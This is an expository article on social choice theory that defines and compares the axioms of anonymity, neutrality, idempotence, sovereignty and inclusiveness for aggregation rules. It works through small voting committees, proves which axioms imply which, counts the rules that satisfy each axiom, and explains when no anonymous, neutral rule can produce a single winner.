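# Anonymity, neutrality, idempotence and sovereignty as axioms for aggregation rules

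## Aggregation rules and the four axioms

An aggregation rule turns the choices of several people into one choice for the group. Elections, juries and boards of trustees all use such rules. Social choice theory, the field that studies them, took shape in eighteenth-century France, where the Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda each defended a particular voting method. Since the middle of the twentieth century, theorists have mostly started with properties that a good rule ought to have, called axioms, and then proved which rules have them. Zwicker explains in *Introduction to the Theory of Voting*, a chapter of the *Handbook of Computational Social Choice*, that scholars stopped relying on whether a voting method looked fair because a method that looks fair can still have unintended consequences.

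Four axioms come up often. Anonymity means that the rule treats all voters alike, and neutrality means that it treats all outcomes alike. Idempotence means that the group adopts any proposal on which everyone agrees, and sovereignty means that every outcome is possible. Zwicker places anonymity and neutrality among the minimal demands that many rules meet with little sacrifice. But even mild axioms can conflict, depending on their exact wording.

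### A committee of three

Suppose three voters must choose the size of a grant from the outcome set X = {*a*, *b*, *c*}, where *a* is small, *b* is medium and *c* is large. Each voter picks one outcome, and a profile lists their choices in the order voter 1, voter 2, voter 3. In the profile (*a*, *a*, *c*), voters 1 and 2 choose a small grant and voter 3 chooses a large one. Each of the three voters has three options, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 profiles.

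An aggregation rule f: Xⁿ → X assigns one outcome to every profile, where n is the number of voters and Xⁿ is the set of all profiles. For this committee of three with three options, f amounts to a table with 27 rows, each showing a profile and its result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* stresses that the table is the rule. Two sets of counting instructions that fill in all 27 rows identically are the same rule, and majority voting among two people is, strictly, a different rule from majority voting among three. Since each row can hold any of three outcomes, there are 3²⁷ possible rules for this committee, about 7.6 trillion. Nearly all of them are absurd, and the axioms serve to exclude those.

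In *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings*, Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci (2026) let a group vote on the standard by which a person counts as having enough to live on, so each outcome in X is a whole system of thresholds rather than a candidate or a sum of money. The definitions of the axioms used here are theirs, and they work for any finite X.

### Reshuffling voters and renaming outcomes

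Anonymity and neutrality are both defined using permutations, which are rearrangements in which nothing is lost or duplicated. *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule* (Goodin and List, 2004) represents votes as a grid with one column per voter and one row per outcome, with a 1 wherever a voter names an outcome. A permutation of voters rearranges the columns, and a permutation of outcomes rearranges the rows.

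Moving columns gives the same slips to different voters. If voters 1 and 3 trade slips, (*a*, *a*, *b*) becomes (*b*, *a*, *a*). Moving rows exchanges the outcomes' names on every slip at once. Turning *a* into *b*, *b* into *c* and *c* into *a*, for example, changes (*a*, *a*, *b*) into (*b*, *b*, *c*). Voters 1 and 2 still agree and voter 3 still dissents, but they now disagree over *b* and *c* instead of *a* and *b*.

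Any permutation is a series of swaps. The renaming just described, for example, results from swapping *b* with *c* and then *a* with *b*. A rule that satisfies anonymity or neutrality for every swap therefore satisfies it for every permutation, so Zwicker defines anonymity by swaps of two voters and neutrality by swaps of two outcomes.

### The axioms in words and symbols

A rule is anonymous if a reshuffle of the slips never changes the result:

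f(x_σ(1), …, x_σ(n)) = f(x₁, …, xₙ) for every profile and every permutation σ of the voters.

Under anonymity, only the tally matters. The committee's 27 profiles reduce to 10 tallies (three unanimous ones, six in which two members outvote the third, and one in which all disagree), so 3¹⁰ = 59,049 of the 7.6 trillion rules are anonymous. Anonymity excludes dictators, chairs with a casting vote, and shareholders whose votes carry different weights. Some unequal arrangements have good reasons behind them. Zwicker mentions the vetoes of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and Goodin and List allow that some expert panels may properly give their members unequal say.

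Neutrality has the same form on the side of the outcomes, with a twist. If everybody's slip undergoes a renaming π, the result must undergo it too:

f(π(x₁), …, π(xₙ)) = π(f(x₁, …, xₙ)) for every profile and every permutation π of X.

Anonymity requires the result to stay the same when voters are permuted, whereas neutrality requires it to change accordingly when outcomes are renamed. So if a neutral rule returns *a* at (*a*, *a*, *b*), it must return *b* at (*b*, *b*, *c*), *c* at (*c*, *c*, *a*), and the choice of voters 1 and 2 at the three other profiles where only voter 3 disagrees. Neutrality rules out any built-in preference for a particular outcome, including the status quo. Here too, some exceptions are defensible. A criminal jury that needs a large majority to convict, and otherwise acquits, violates neutrality on purpose because the law presumes innocence.

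Idempotence covers only the profiles in which everyone agrees:

f(x, …, x) = x for every x in X.

Idempotence excludes rules that override a unanimous vote. For our committee, it determines three rows of the table, (*a*, *a*, *a*), (*b*, *b*, *b*) and (*c*, *c*, *c*), and leaves the other 24 open.

Sovereignty is weaker than idempotence. It requires that for every y in X there is at least one profile x with f(x) = y, so every outcome in X is possible. But the profile that leads to y may be one in which nobody named y.

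Basili and colleagues add another condition, inclusiveness, to these four. A rule is inclusive if, for each voter, there is some profile in which that voter can change the result by submitting a different ballot while the others keep theirs. This excludes dummy voters, whose ballots never affect the result. Inclusiveness requires much less than anonymity, since a rule can be inclusive even if it counts one voter's ballot three times and another's once.

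### Five rules

Five simple rules show that a rule can satisfy some of the axioms and violate others. The dictator rule returns whatever voter 1 writes. The constant rule always returns *a*. Plurality returns the outcome named on the most slips and breaks ties in the order *a*, *b*, *c*. The median rule orders the slips from smallest to largest and returns the middle one. The last rule returns a grant size only if all three members name it, and otherwise keeps the status quo, *a*.

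| Rule | Anonymity | Neutrality | Idempotence | Sovereignty | Inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | fails | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Constant | passes | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Plurality with a tie-breaking order | passes | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| Median | passes | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| Unanimity or status quo | passes | fails | passes | passes | passes |

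Most of the entries are quick to check, but the neutrality column needs more care. Plurality fails neutrality because of its tie-breaking order. At (*a*, *b*, *c*) every outcome has one vote and plurality returns *a*. Swapping the names *a* and *b* on all the slips gives (*b*, *a*, *c*), where a neutral rule would return *b*, but the tie-break still picks *a*. The median fails on the same pair of profiles because it returns *b* both times, while neutrality requires a change from *b* to *a*. It does respect the swap of *a* and *c*, which only reverses the order from small to large. The status-quo rule returns *a* at (*b*, *b*, *c*). Swapping *a* and *c* should change the result to *c*, but the members still disagree, so the rule still returns *a*.

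The last three rows of the table are identical, although the rules are not much alike. The status-quo rule returns *a* at 25 of the 27 profiles, but it still passes idempotence and sovereignty because it returns *b* at (*b*, *b*, *b*) and *c* at (*c*, *c*, *c*). Plurality and the median are more alike than their descriptions suggest. Whenever at least two of the three members agree, both rules return their choice, so the rules differ only at the six profiles in which all three members disagree. If the tie-breaking order had begun with *b*, they would have been the same rule. With five members, no tie-breaking order makes them identical, because at (*a*, *a*, *b*, *c*, *c*) the median is *b*, which has the fewest votes.

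No rule in the table is both anonymous and neutral, because no rule of this kind can be both when there are three voters and three outcomes.

### Other ballots, other kinds of result

So far every voter has cast a vote-for-one ballot, which names a single outcome. The main alternative is the ranking ballot, on which a voter orders all the outcomes from best to worst. Three outcomes can be ranked in six ways, so the three-member committee would have 216 profiles instead of 27. Goodin and List distinguish the balloting procedure, which determines what information the group collects, from the aggregation procedure, which determines how the group uses that information. The distinction is useful because a country can often change how officials count votes more easily than how millions of people cast them.

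A vote-for-one ballot can leave out important information about voters' preferences. In an example from Zwicker, 102 of 303 voters rank the outcomes *a*, *b*, *c*, another 101 rank them *b*, *c*, *a*, and the remaining 100 rank them *c*, *b*, *a*. If each voter names only a favourite, *a* wins with 102 votes, even though 201 voters rank *a* last and *b* would beat either rival in a head-to-head contest.

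Anonymity and neutrality carry over to rankings, because outcomes can be renamed within a ranking just as they can on a ballot with one name. They also carry over to approval ballots, on which a voter marks every acceptable outcome, and *Anchor-proofness in Voting* (2026) defines them there by the same two permutations. Idempotence has to be restated, because a ranking is not an outcome and a rule therefore cannot return what every voter submitted. The usual replacement, which *Robust Voting Rules on the Interval Domain* (2025) calls unanimity, is that if all voters have the same favourite, that favourite wins.

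A single-valued, or resolute, rule always returns exactly one outcome, as all five rules in the table do, while a set-valued rule may return several tied outcomes. Plurality without a tie-breaking order is set-valued. At (*a*, *b*, *c*) it returns all three outcomes, which leaves the size of the committee's one grant undecided. This rule is anonymous, and it is also neutral because renaming the outcomes renames the tied set in the same way.

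Some rules, which theorists call social welfare functions, return a complete ranking of the outcomes. Plurality scores can produce one by ordering the outcomes by votes received. Ballots and results are again the same kind of thing, so idempotence could mean just that if all voters submit the same ranking, the group adopts it. Authors usually require a stronger condition. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) applies unanimity to each pair of outcomes, so if all voters place one outcome above another, the group ranking must do so as well. Suppose the three members submit the rankings *a*, *b*, *c*; *a*, *c*, *b*; and *c*, *a*, *b*. Plain idempotence doesn't apply because the ballots differ, but the pairwise version requires the group to place *a* above *b* because all three members do.

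### Where the axioms come from, and their other names

Sovereignty first appeared as a condition on rules that combine individual rankings into a social one. It is already in the economist Kenneth Arrow's article *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), though histories often date it to his book *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951). Arrow calls such a rule "imposed" if there is some pair of outcomes x and y for which society can never rank y strictly above x, even when every citizen does. In such a society, he writes, "some preferences are taboo". The constant rule is the extreme case, and Arrow connects it with Plato and the idea of a social good that exists whatever anyone wants. The section that rules out imposition is titled "The Condition of Citizens' Sovereignty", by analogy with consumers' sovereignty in economics. In the text, though, Arrow uses the phrase for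 two conditions together, non-imposition and a requirement that more support for an outcome must not hurt it. Later writers mostly use the name for non-imposition alone.

The other two axioms, anonymity and neutrality, owe their classic form to May (1952), *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, which considers choices between two outcomes, with indifference allowed. Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, sets out the conditions in symbols. Voter i's position Dᵢ is 1 for one outcome, −1 for the other, or 0 for neither, and the group's decision f(D₁, …, Dₙ) takes the same values. The rule must be decisive (it gives exactly one answer at every profile), egalitarian, neutral, and positively responsive, which means roughly that one more vote breaks a tie. "Egalitarian" is another name for anonymous. Neutrality becomes a single equation, f(−D₁, …,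 −Dₙ) = −f(D₁, …, Dₙ), because two outcomes can be renamed only by swapping them. For each condition, Hansen also gives a rule that breaks it and keeps the others. If voter 1's vote counts twice, the rule is no longer egalitarian, and if one outcome needs a two-thirds majority, it is no longer neutral. May did not include a separate condition for unanimity and did not need one, because simple majority voting is the only rule that satisfies all four conditions.

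The names of these axioms vary. Some authors, including Weisstein in *May's Theorem*, call a neutral rule for two outcomes "dual". Idempotence is more often called "unanimity" or "respect for unanimity", and sovereignty "ontoness" (a function is onto if it reaches every possible value) or "non-imposition". Definitions can also differ under the same name. For a set-valued rule, Zwicker calls an outcome's fate imposed if it can never win alone, so an outcome that can only tie for first place does not count as reachable. Endriss (2015), in *The Axiomatic Method in Social Choice Theory*, uses "neutrality" in two senses. For rules that combine rankings, it is the renaming condition given above, while for groups that vote on a list of propositions, it means that if exactly the same people accept two propositions, the group must accept both or reject both.

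## Which axioms imply which

For single-valued rules f: Xⁿ → X, Basili and colleagues note that idempotence and neutrality each imply sovereignty, and that anonymity and sovereignty together imply inclusiveness. Savaglio and Vannucci (2022) recorded the same implications earlier, in *Strategy-proof aggregation rules in median semilattices with applications to preference aggregation*. None of these implications holds in reverse. Neutrality also implies idempotence, a less familiar result that requires at least three outcomes.

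### Three short proofs

Idempotence gives sovereignty at once. For any outcome y, the profile (y, …, y) leads to y, so y is reachable.

Neutrality also implies sovereignty. Take any profile (x₁, …, xₙ) and let y be its result. Let z be any other outcome, and let π be the renaming that swaps y and z. By neutrality, f(π(x₁), …, π(xₙ)) = π(y) = z, so z is reachable too. For example, if a grant committee can never award a large grant, whatever its members write, its rule is not neutral.

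Anonymity and sovereignty together imply inclusiveness if X has at least two outcomes. Suppose an anonymous rule has a dummy, say voter 1, and voter 2 changes a slip from *a* to *b*. If voters 1 and 2 traded slips both before and after this change, anonymity would keep each result the same. But in the traded version voter 1 makes the change from *a* to *b*, which has no effect. So voter 2 is also a dummy, and by the same argument so is everyone else. Any profile can be reached from any other by changing one slip at a time, so the rule is constant and therefore not sovereign.

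The last proof needs both premises, since the constant rule is anonymous, the dictator rule is sovereign, and neither is inclusive.

### Why the converses fail

Sovereignty is weaker than idempotence and does not imply it, even for anonymous rules. For example, if two voters choose x and y from three grant sizes, numbered 0, 1 and 2, the rule could return x + y mod 3. This rule is anonymous because x + y = y + x, and sovereign because (0, y) gives y. It is not idempotent, because (1, 1) gives 2. It is also not neutral, because a neutral rule that returns 0 at (0, 0) must return 1 at (1, 1).

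A rule can be inclusive and sovereign without being anonymous. Under x − y mod 3, each voter can change the result, and every outcome is reachable because (y, 0) leads to y. But (1, 0) leads to 1 and (0, 1) leads to 2, so swapping the two votes changes the result. Inclusiveness doesn't imply sovereignty, either. A rule that returns *a* when two voters agree and *b* when they disagree is inclusive and anonymous, but it never returns *c*.

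Idempotence does not imply neutrality, since plurality with a tie-breaking order is idempotent but not neutral. Anonymity alone implies none of the other three axioms, since the constant rule is anonymous but fails all of them.

### From neutrality to idempotence

In the committee of three, a neutral rule must return *b* at (*b*, *b*, *b*). If it returned *a*, swapping the names *a* and *c* on every slip would leave the profile unchanged, since no slip mentions either, so the result would still have to be *a*. But neutrality requires the result to change from *a* to *c*. The rule therefore cannot return *a*, and by the same reasoning it cannot return *c*.

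With m ≥ 3 outcomes, every neutral rule is idempotent. If every vote is for x and a neutral rule returns some other outcome r, there is a third outcome s. Swapping r and s leaves the profile unchanged, so the result must also stay the same. But neutrality requires the swap to change the result from r to s, which is a contradiction, so the rule must return x.

With two outcomes, the only renaming that keeps *a* in place also keeps *b* in place, so neutrality cannot exclude *b* after a unanimous vote for *a*. For example, the minority rule for three voters, which returns the outcome with fewer votes, is anonymous and neutral, but it returns *b* when all three vote for *a*. For any number of voters, exactly half of all neutral rules for two outcomes fail idempotence, because a neutral rule may return either outcome at (*a*, …, *a*), and that choice determines only the result at (*b*, …, *b*).

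Some authors exclude such rules by definition. Polyakov (2026), in *What aggregation rules can be classified as logical concepts?*, counts a function as an aggregation rule only if it respects unanimity, and remarks that it is "hard to find any argument against the unanimity condition". The requirement matters in that paper because many of its rules settle each pair of options separately, so every decision is a choice between two. Neutrality and unanimity together do not guarantee that a vote helps the outcome it names. One of Polyakov's rules for three voters amounts to reversing voter 1's ballot and then taking the majority. It is neutral, and a unanimous vote still succeeds because voters 2 and 3 outvote the reversed ballot. Polyakov points out that this rule makes sense if voters 2 and 3 are right with some probability α above one half and voter 1 is right only with probability 1 − α.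 No other neutral rule that settles pairs separately then has a better chance of a correct decision.

The swap argument also applies to divided votes. If the voters leave out two or more outcomes, a neutral rule cannot return any of them, because swapping two of them changes no slip. If they leave out exactly one, the rule may return it. A unanimous vote leaves out m − 1 outcomes, so neutrality implies idempotence unless m = 2.

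Savaglio and Vannucci call a rule "bi-idempotent" if it returns one of the two proposals whenever the voters split into two camps, each with a single proposal. Neutrality implies bi-idempotence except when there are exactly three outcomes, because two proposals then leave out a single outcome, which a neutral rule can return. Similarly, when three voters name three different outcomes, a neutral rule can return an outcome nobody named only if there are exactly four outcomes. For example, a rule on four outcomes could return the shared choice if all three voters agree, the dissenter's choice if only two agree, and the remaining outcome if all three differ. This rule is both anonymous and neutral. With five or more outcomes, a neutral rule for three voters always returns something that one of them named, though it may still be the dissenter's proposal.

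### All sixteen rules for two voters and two outcomes

With two voters and two outcomes, there are four profiles and therefore 2⁴ = 16 rules, few enough to list. In the table, a string such as aabb gives a rule's results at (*a*, *a*), (*a*, *b*), (*b*, *a*) and (*b*, *b*), in that order.

| Rules | Results | Anonymity | Neutrality | Idempotence | Sovereignty | Inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
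| Constant | aaaa, bbbb | passes | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Dictator | aabb, abab | fails | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Opposite of one voter's ballot | bbaa, baba | fails | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| One outcome needs both votes | aaab, abbb | passes | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| Opposite of the row above | bbba, baaa | passes | fails | fails | passes | passes |
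| One outcome for agreement, the other for disagreement | abba, baab | passes | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| One outcome at a single divided profile, the other elsewhere | abaa, aaba, babb, bbab | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |

Eight rules are anonymous, because anonymity requires the same result at (*a*, *b*) and (*b*, *a*), which leaves three free choices (2³ = 8). Four are neutral, because neutrality makes the results at (*b*, *b*) and (*b*, *a*) the opposites of those at (*a*, *a*) and (*a*, *b*), which leaves two free choices. Four are idempotent, because idempotence fixes the results at (*a*, *a*) and (*b*, *b*) and also leaves two free choices. Fourteen are sovereign, all except the two constant rules.

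The ten inclusive rules consist of the six that are both anonymous and sovereign, as the proof requires, and four that are not anonymous. The four neutral rules each copy or invert a single voter's ballot, so none is anonymous. If two voters disagree, anonymity requires the outcome to stay the same when they swap ballots, but neutrality requires it to reverse, so no rule can satisfy both. The same conflict arises in many larger groups.

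### Two voters and three outcomes

Adding a third outcome raises the number of profiles to nine and the number of rules to 3⁹ = 19,683. Most of these rules, 18,150, satisfy sovereignty because they reach all three outcomes. Idempotence fixes the outcome for three of the nine profiles, which leaves 3⁶ = 729 rules. Anonymity alone also leaves 729, and neutrality alone leaves three.

With two voters and three outcomes, neutrality implies idempotence, which settles the results at (*a*, *a*), (*b*, *b*) and (*c*, *c*). In the other six profiles the voters choose different outcomes, and each of these profiles can be obtained from (*a*, *b*) by exactly one renaming of the outcomes. The result at (*a*, *b*) therefore determines the results at the other five. If it is *a*, voter 1 is a dictator, and if it is *b*, voter 2 is. If it is *c*, the rule returns the shared choice when the voters agree and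 the outcome neither named when they disagree.

This rule can be written as 2x + 2y mod 3. It is x + y mod 3 with the results 1 and 2 swapped, which restores neutrality and idempotence. The rule satisfies all four axioms and inclusiveness, which no rule for the committee of three can do. It is still a strange way to make decisions, because if one member wants a small grant and the other a medium one, the applicant gets a large one.

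The same method gives the number of neutral rules for the committee of three. Its 27 profiles fall into five patterns: all agree, voter 1 dissents, voter 2 dissents, voter 3 dissents, or all differ. Under neutrality, the result at one profile determines the results at all others with the same pattern. Only one result is possible when all agree, and three are possible for each of the other four patterns. So 3⁴ = 81 rules are neutral, compared with 59,049 that are anonymous.

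With two voters and four or more outcomes, the only neutral rules are the two dictatorships. Algebraists proved this, calling neutral functions homogeneous, a term that goes back at least to Marczewski (1964), *Homogeneous operations and homogeneous algebras*. Szabó and Szendrei (1979), in *Almost all algebras with triply transitive automorphism groups are functionally complete*, show that it is enough for the rule to be neutral under a set of renamings that can carry any three different outcomes to any other three. If f(*a*, *b*) were a third outcome *c*, one of these renamings would keep *a* and *b* in place and carry *c* to a fourth outcome *d*, so f(*a*, *b*) would have to equal both *c* and *d*. Hence f(*a*, *b*) is *a* or *b*, and the renamings make the same voter win on every other pair.

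Szabó and Szendrei build on a theorem of Béla Csákány about what one can construct from neutral rules. If one takes a neutral rule that is not a dictatorship, feeds its results back into it as ballots, and allows some ballots to be constants, one can generally construct every function from profiles to outcomes, for any number of voters. The exceptions are rules that generate the same functions as one of six small systems, most of which have already come up. Three of these are the inversion of a single ballot between two outcomes, the two-voter rule 2x + 2y mod 3, and the four-outcome rule that returns the dissenter's vote. The other three are for three voters and two outcomes: the majority rule, the rule that returns *a* if an odd number of voters name it, and the opposite of that rule. Majority rule is an exception because, however one combines it with itself and with constants, an extra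 vote for an outcome can never make that outcome lose. The minority rule is not an exception, because it can invert a ballot, and combining it with inversion gives every other function.

### When the result can be a tie

If a rule may return several tied outcomes, neutrality no longer implies sovereignty. The rule that always declares a tie among all outcomes is anonymous, and it is neutral because renaming the outcomes leaves the full set X unchanged. But it is not sovereign, because *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) and *On the Indecisiveness of Kelly-Strategyproof Social Choice Functions* (Brandt, Bullinger and Lederer, 2021) both require each outcome to win alone for some profile. Brandt and colleagues find this condition "almost imperative" for single-valued rules, where it only means that f is onto. It is more restrictive for set-valued rules, where it excludes what they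 call 2-plurality, which returns every outcome whose score is at least the second-highest and so always returns at least two.

Part of the earlier argument also applies to set-valued rules. If a neutral set-valued rule returns y alone at some profile, then swapping y and z throughout the profile gives one at which it returns z alone. So if one outcome can win alone, every outcome can.

When ties are possible, a rule can be anonymous, neutral and sovereign without being idempotent. After a unanimous vote for *x*, a neutral rule must return a set that stays the same when the other outcomes trade names. The only such sets are *x* alone, everything except *x*, and all the outcomes together. The rule that returns the outcomes with the fewest votes is anonymous and neutral, and it excludes *x* whenever the vote for *x* is unanimous. With two voters and three outcomes, this rule is also sovereign,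 because the votes (*a*, *b*) lead to *c* alone.

### When only some renamings count

Full neutrality is often too strong a requirement. Bubboloni and Gori (2017), in *Breaking ties in collective decision making*, mention committees that give female job candidates an advantage over male ones, and propose a weaker condition for such cases. A rule is neutral with respect to a group G of renamings if it satisfies the neutrality equation for every π in G. A group here is a collection that contains the reverse of each of its members and the combination of any two. A committee that treats women and men differently, but all women alike and all men alike, would use the group of renamings that carry women to women and men to men.

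Neutrality with respect to G still gives sovereignty if, for any two outcomes, G contains a renaming that carries the first to the second, because the original proof used only one renaming that carries y to z. This condition is not necessary. Suppose the shortlist consists of two women and two men, and G contains exactly the renamings that carry women to women and men to men. After a unanimous vote for one of the women, swapping the two men changes no slip, so by neutrality it cannot change the winner, who must therefore be a woman. Swapping the two women then shows that the other woman can win too. The same argument applies to the men, so every candidate can win.

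Neutrality with respect to G implies idempotence if and only if, for every outcome x, x is the only outcome that stays in place under every renaming in G that keeps x in place. The earlier proof, with G in place of the set of all renamings, shows that this condition is sufficient. To see that it is necessary, suppose that some outcome y other than x stays in place under every renaming in G that keeps x in place. Then the following rule is neutral with respect to G but not idempotent. For each π in G, it returns π(y) after a unanimous vote for π(x), and at all other profiles it returns voter 1's ballot. The rule is well defined because two renamings in G that send x to the same outcome differ only by a renaming that keeps x in place. That renaming also keeps y in place, so the two renamings send y to the same outcome.

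On the shortlist with two women and two men, the rule may return the second woman after a unanimous vote for the first. With three women and three men, this could not happen, because a renaming could swap the other two women. In general, if G consists of the renamings that keep each outcome in its class, idempotence follows when every class has at least three members. A class with one member can break idempotence for outcomes in the other classes. For example, if the status quo is in a class of its own, every renaming in G leaves it in place, so "always keep the status quo" satisfies this weaker form of neutrality but is neither idempotent nor sovereign.

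Neutrality with respect to a group of renamings can also imply sovereignty without implying idempotence. Suppose a club is choosing one of the twelve hours on a clock face for its meeting, and only rotations of the dial count as renamings. Any hour can be rotated to any other, so every hour is a possible outcome of any neutral rule. But neutrality does not imply idempotence here, because the only rotation that keeps one hour in place keeps them all in place. For example, a rule that sets the meeting one hour later than voter 1 proposes is neutral with respect to rotations but never selects the hour that everyone proposes.

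Bubboloni and Gori weaken anonymity as well as neutrality, requiring only partial symmetry among the voters in the same way. The proof of inclusiveness still works if the permitted exchanges of slips can move any voter's slip to any other voter. It fails if the symmetry covers only the members other than a president, because a rule that lets the president decide alone satisfies that symmetry but makes every other member a dummy.

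Rules that combine rankings into a group ranking are the most important case of restricted renaming. Three outcomes have six strict rankings, so if X is the set of these rankings, there are 6! = 720 ways to rename its members. Neutrality in the usual sense involves only the six that come from renaming the three outcomes. Those six can carry any ranking to any other, so a neutral rule that returns strict rankings is sovereign. Neutrality does not imply idempotence, however, because only the trivial renaming of the outcomes leaves a strict ranking unchanged. For example, the rule that returns the reverse of voter 1's ranking is neutral but not idempotent. If rankings may contain ties, neutrality does not imply sovereignty either. Every renaming leaves the ranking that ties all outcomes unchanged, so a rule that always returns that ranking is neutral but not sovereign.

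### Ranking ballots and the chain from efficiency

When voters rank the outcomes and the rule returns a single winner, neutrality still implies sovereignty, by the same proof. *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality* (2010) proves the same implication in a lemma for implementable rules when voters report a numerical value for each outcome. A rule is implementable if suitable payments can ensure that no voter gains by reporting false values.

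With ranking ballots, neutrality and sovereignty together do not imply unanimity. The rule "elect voter 1's last choice" is neutral, since renaming the outcomes on all ballots renames that voter's last choice too, and it is sovereign, because voter 1 can put any outcome last. But if all voters agree on a favourite, it elects a different outcome. The argument for vote-for-one ballots relied on renamings that leave a profile unchanged. It fails here because a ranking ballot lists every outcome, so any renaming that changes at least one name alters every ballot. With two voters and three outcomes, there are 36 profiles, which renaming sorts into six families of six. A neutral rule may choose any of the three outcomes at one profile in each family, which fixes its choices at the other five. That gives 3⁶ = 729 neutral rules, compared with three for vote-for-one ballots.

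With ranking ballots, respect for unanimity requires another axiom, such as efficiency. Grossi states that, in this setting, efficiency implies unanimity, which implies sovereignty. An efficient rule never elects an outcome if all voters prefer some other one. If every voter ranks x first, efficiency excludes every other alternative, so x must win. Unanimity implies sovereignty because each alternative wins at any profile where every voter ranks it first.

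Unanimity does not imply Pareto efficiency, and sovereignty does not imply unanimity. A rule that elects the common favourite if there is one, and *a* otherwise, respects unanimity. But if one voter ranks the outcomes *b*, *c*, *a* and the other ranks them *c*, *b*, *a*, it elects *a*, which both rank last. A rule that always elects voter 1's last choice satisfies sovereignty, since any outcome can be elected, but it does not respect unanimity.

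Counting the neutral rules for two voters and three outcomes shows how many each step excludes. All 729 are sovereign. Unanimity fixes the winner in the two of the six families where the voters share a favourite, which leaves 3⁴ = 81 rules. Efficiency also restricts the other four families. In three of them, both voters rank one outcome below another, which rules it out and leaves two possible winners. In the fourth, the voters' rankings are opposites and all three outcomes remain possible. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 efficient rules.

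Brandt and colleagues discuss near unanimity, a stronger relative of unanimity under which x must win alone if at least n − 1 of the n voters rank it first. For three or more voters it implies unanimity, but it neither implies efficiency nor follows from it. A dictatorship is efficient but fails near unanimity when all the other voters share a favourite that differs from the dictator's. If three voters have the favourites *b*, *c* and *d* and all rank *a* last, near unanimity does not restrict the outcome, so a rule that satisfies it may still elect *a*, which is inefficient.

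Grossi also argues in the other direction, from sovereignty to unanimity, using monotonicity. A rule is monotonic if a winning outcome still wins after some voters move it up their ballots without changing the order of the other outcomes. The argument works when there are two outcomes. By sovereignty, each outcome x wins at some profile. By monotonicity, x still wins after every voter moves it to the top, which gives the only profile where everyone ranks x first.

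With three outcomes, there are many profiles at which everyone ranks x first, and sovereignty and monotonicity in this form guarantee that x wins at only some of them. For example, a rule could elect voter 1's favourite, except that it elects *c* when voter 1 submits *a*, *c*, *b*. This rule is sovereign. It is also monotonic, because a favourite cannot move any higher, and raising *c* on the exceptional ballot gives *c*, *a*, *b*, where *c* still wins. Yet if all voters submit *a*, *c*, *b*, their common favourite loses. So Grossi's implication fails for three or more outcomes unless the premise is strengthened. It is enough to require that a winner still wins as long as no voter moves it below an outcome it was previously above, even if the other outcomes change places. Then if x wins at any profile, it wins at every profile where all voters rank it first. Strategy-proof rules for ranking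 ballots satisfy this stronger condition, so for them sovereignty and unanimity are equivalent.

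## When anonymity and neutrality rule out a single winner

As the table of sixteen rules showed, no rule for two voters and two outcomes is both anonymous and neutral. When voter 1 names *a* and voter 2 names *b*, exchanging their votes turns (*a*, *b*) into (*b*, *a*), and so does swapping the names of the outcomes. Anonymity therefore requires (*b*, *a*) to have the same winner as (*a*, *b*), while neutrality requires it to have the other winner.

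Xia (2022), in *Most Equitable Voting Rules*, calls this the ANR impossibility, after anonymity, neutrality and resolvability, another name for single-valuedness. With two outcomes, the impossibility holds exactly when the number of voters is even. The proof works for any even number because half the voters can name *a* and half *b*, while with an odd number majority rule satisfies both axioms and always gives a single winner. Dhar, Mittal and Thomas (2026), in *Existence of Fair Resolute Voting Rules*, look for weaker fairness conditions that a single-winner rule can satisfy with an even number of voters.

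### One name on each ballot

Even with more outcomes, an anonymous rule can use only the tally. Suppose *y* and *z* received the same number of votes. Swapping their names leaves the tally unchanged, so the result cannot change. But neutrality would turn a win for *y* into a win for *z*, so neither can win. The winner must therefore have a vote total that no other outcome shares. If two outcomes receive no votes, neither can win, because both have a total of zero.

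This condition is also sufficient. If every possible tally contains at least one unshared total, the rule "elect the outcome with the highest unshared total" always returns one winner, and it is anonymous and neutral because it depends only on the totals. So such a rule exists for n voters and m outcomes unless the votes can be split so that every outcome has the same total as another.

| Outcomes | How every total can be shared | A rule exists when |
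|---|---|---|
| 2 | one pair | n is odd |
| 3 | one trio | n is not divisible by 3 |
| 4 | two pairs | n is odd |
| 5 | a pair and a trio | n = 1 |
| 6 | three pairs, or two trios | n is divisible by neither 2 nor 3 |
| 7 or more | a pair and a trio, the rest with no votes | n = 1 |

Two pairs of outcomes with s and t votes per outcome use 2s + 2t votes, so this split is possible exactly when the number of votes is even. A pair and a trio use 2s + 3t votes, which can be any whole number except 1, so with five outcomes any group of two or more voters can cast votes that rule out a single winner. The same pair and trio rule out a single winner for seven or more outcomes, because at least two outcomes are left over and all have zero votes. This argument fails for six outcomes because only one outcome is left over, and it may be the only one with zero votes.

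Xia's Theorem 1 states the general condition as a problem of making change, with group sizes as the coin values. No anonymous and neutral rule exists if the outcomes can be divided into groups of at least two so that n is a sum of group sizes, where a size may be used repeatedly or not at all. Each use of a group's size stands for one vote for each outcome in that group. For vote-for-one ballots this is the condition derived above. Theorem 2 covers ballots on which voters may list up to some maximum number of outcomes, and it agrees with the table for a large electorate. With five outcomes, or seven or more, Xia shows that no rule exists once n reaches m²/2, which is 25 voters for seven outcomes. Dividing the outcomes into pairs and trios lowers that threshold to two voters, because every whole number from two up is a sum of twos and threes. The lower threshold also holds for the longer ballots,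 since every voter may choose to list just one outcome.

### What the surviving rules do

When two voters choose among three outcomes and disagree, the totals are 1, 1 and 0. An anonymous and neutral rule with a single winner cannot break the tie between the two outcomes with one vote each, so it must elect the outcome that nobody chose. The only such rule is 2x + 2y mod 3 from the previous section.

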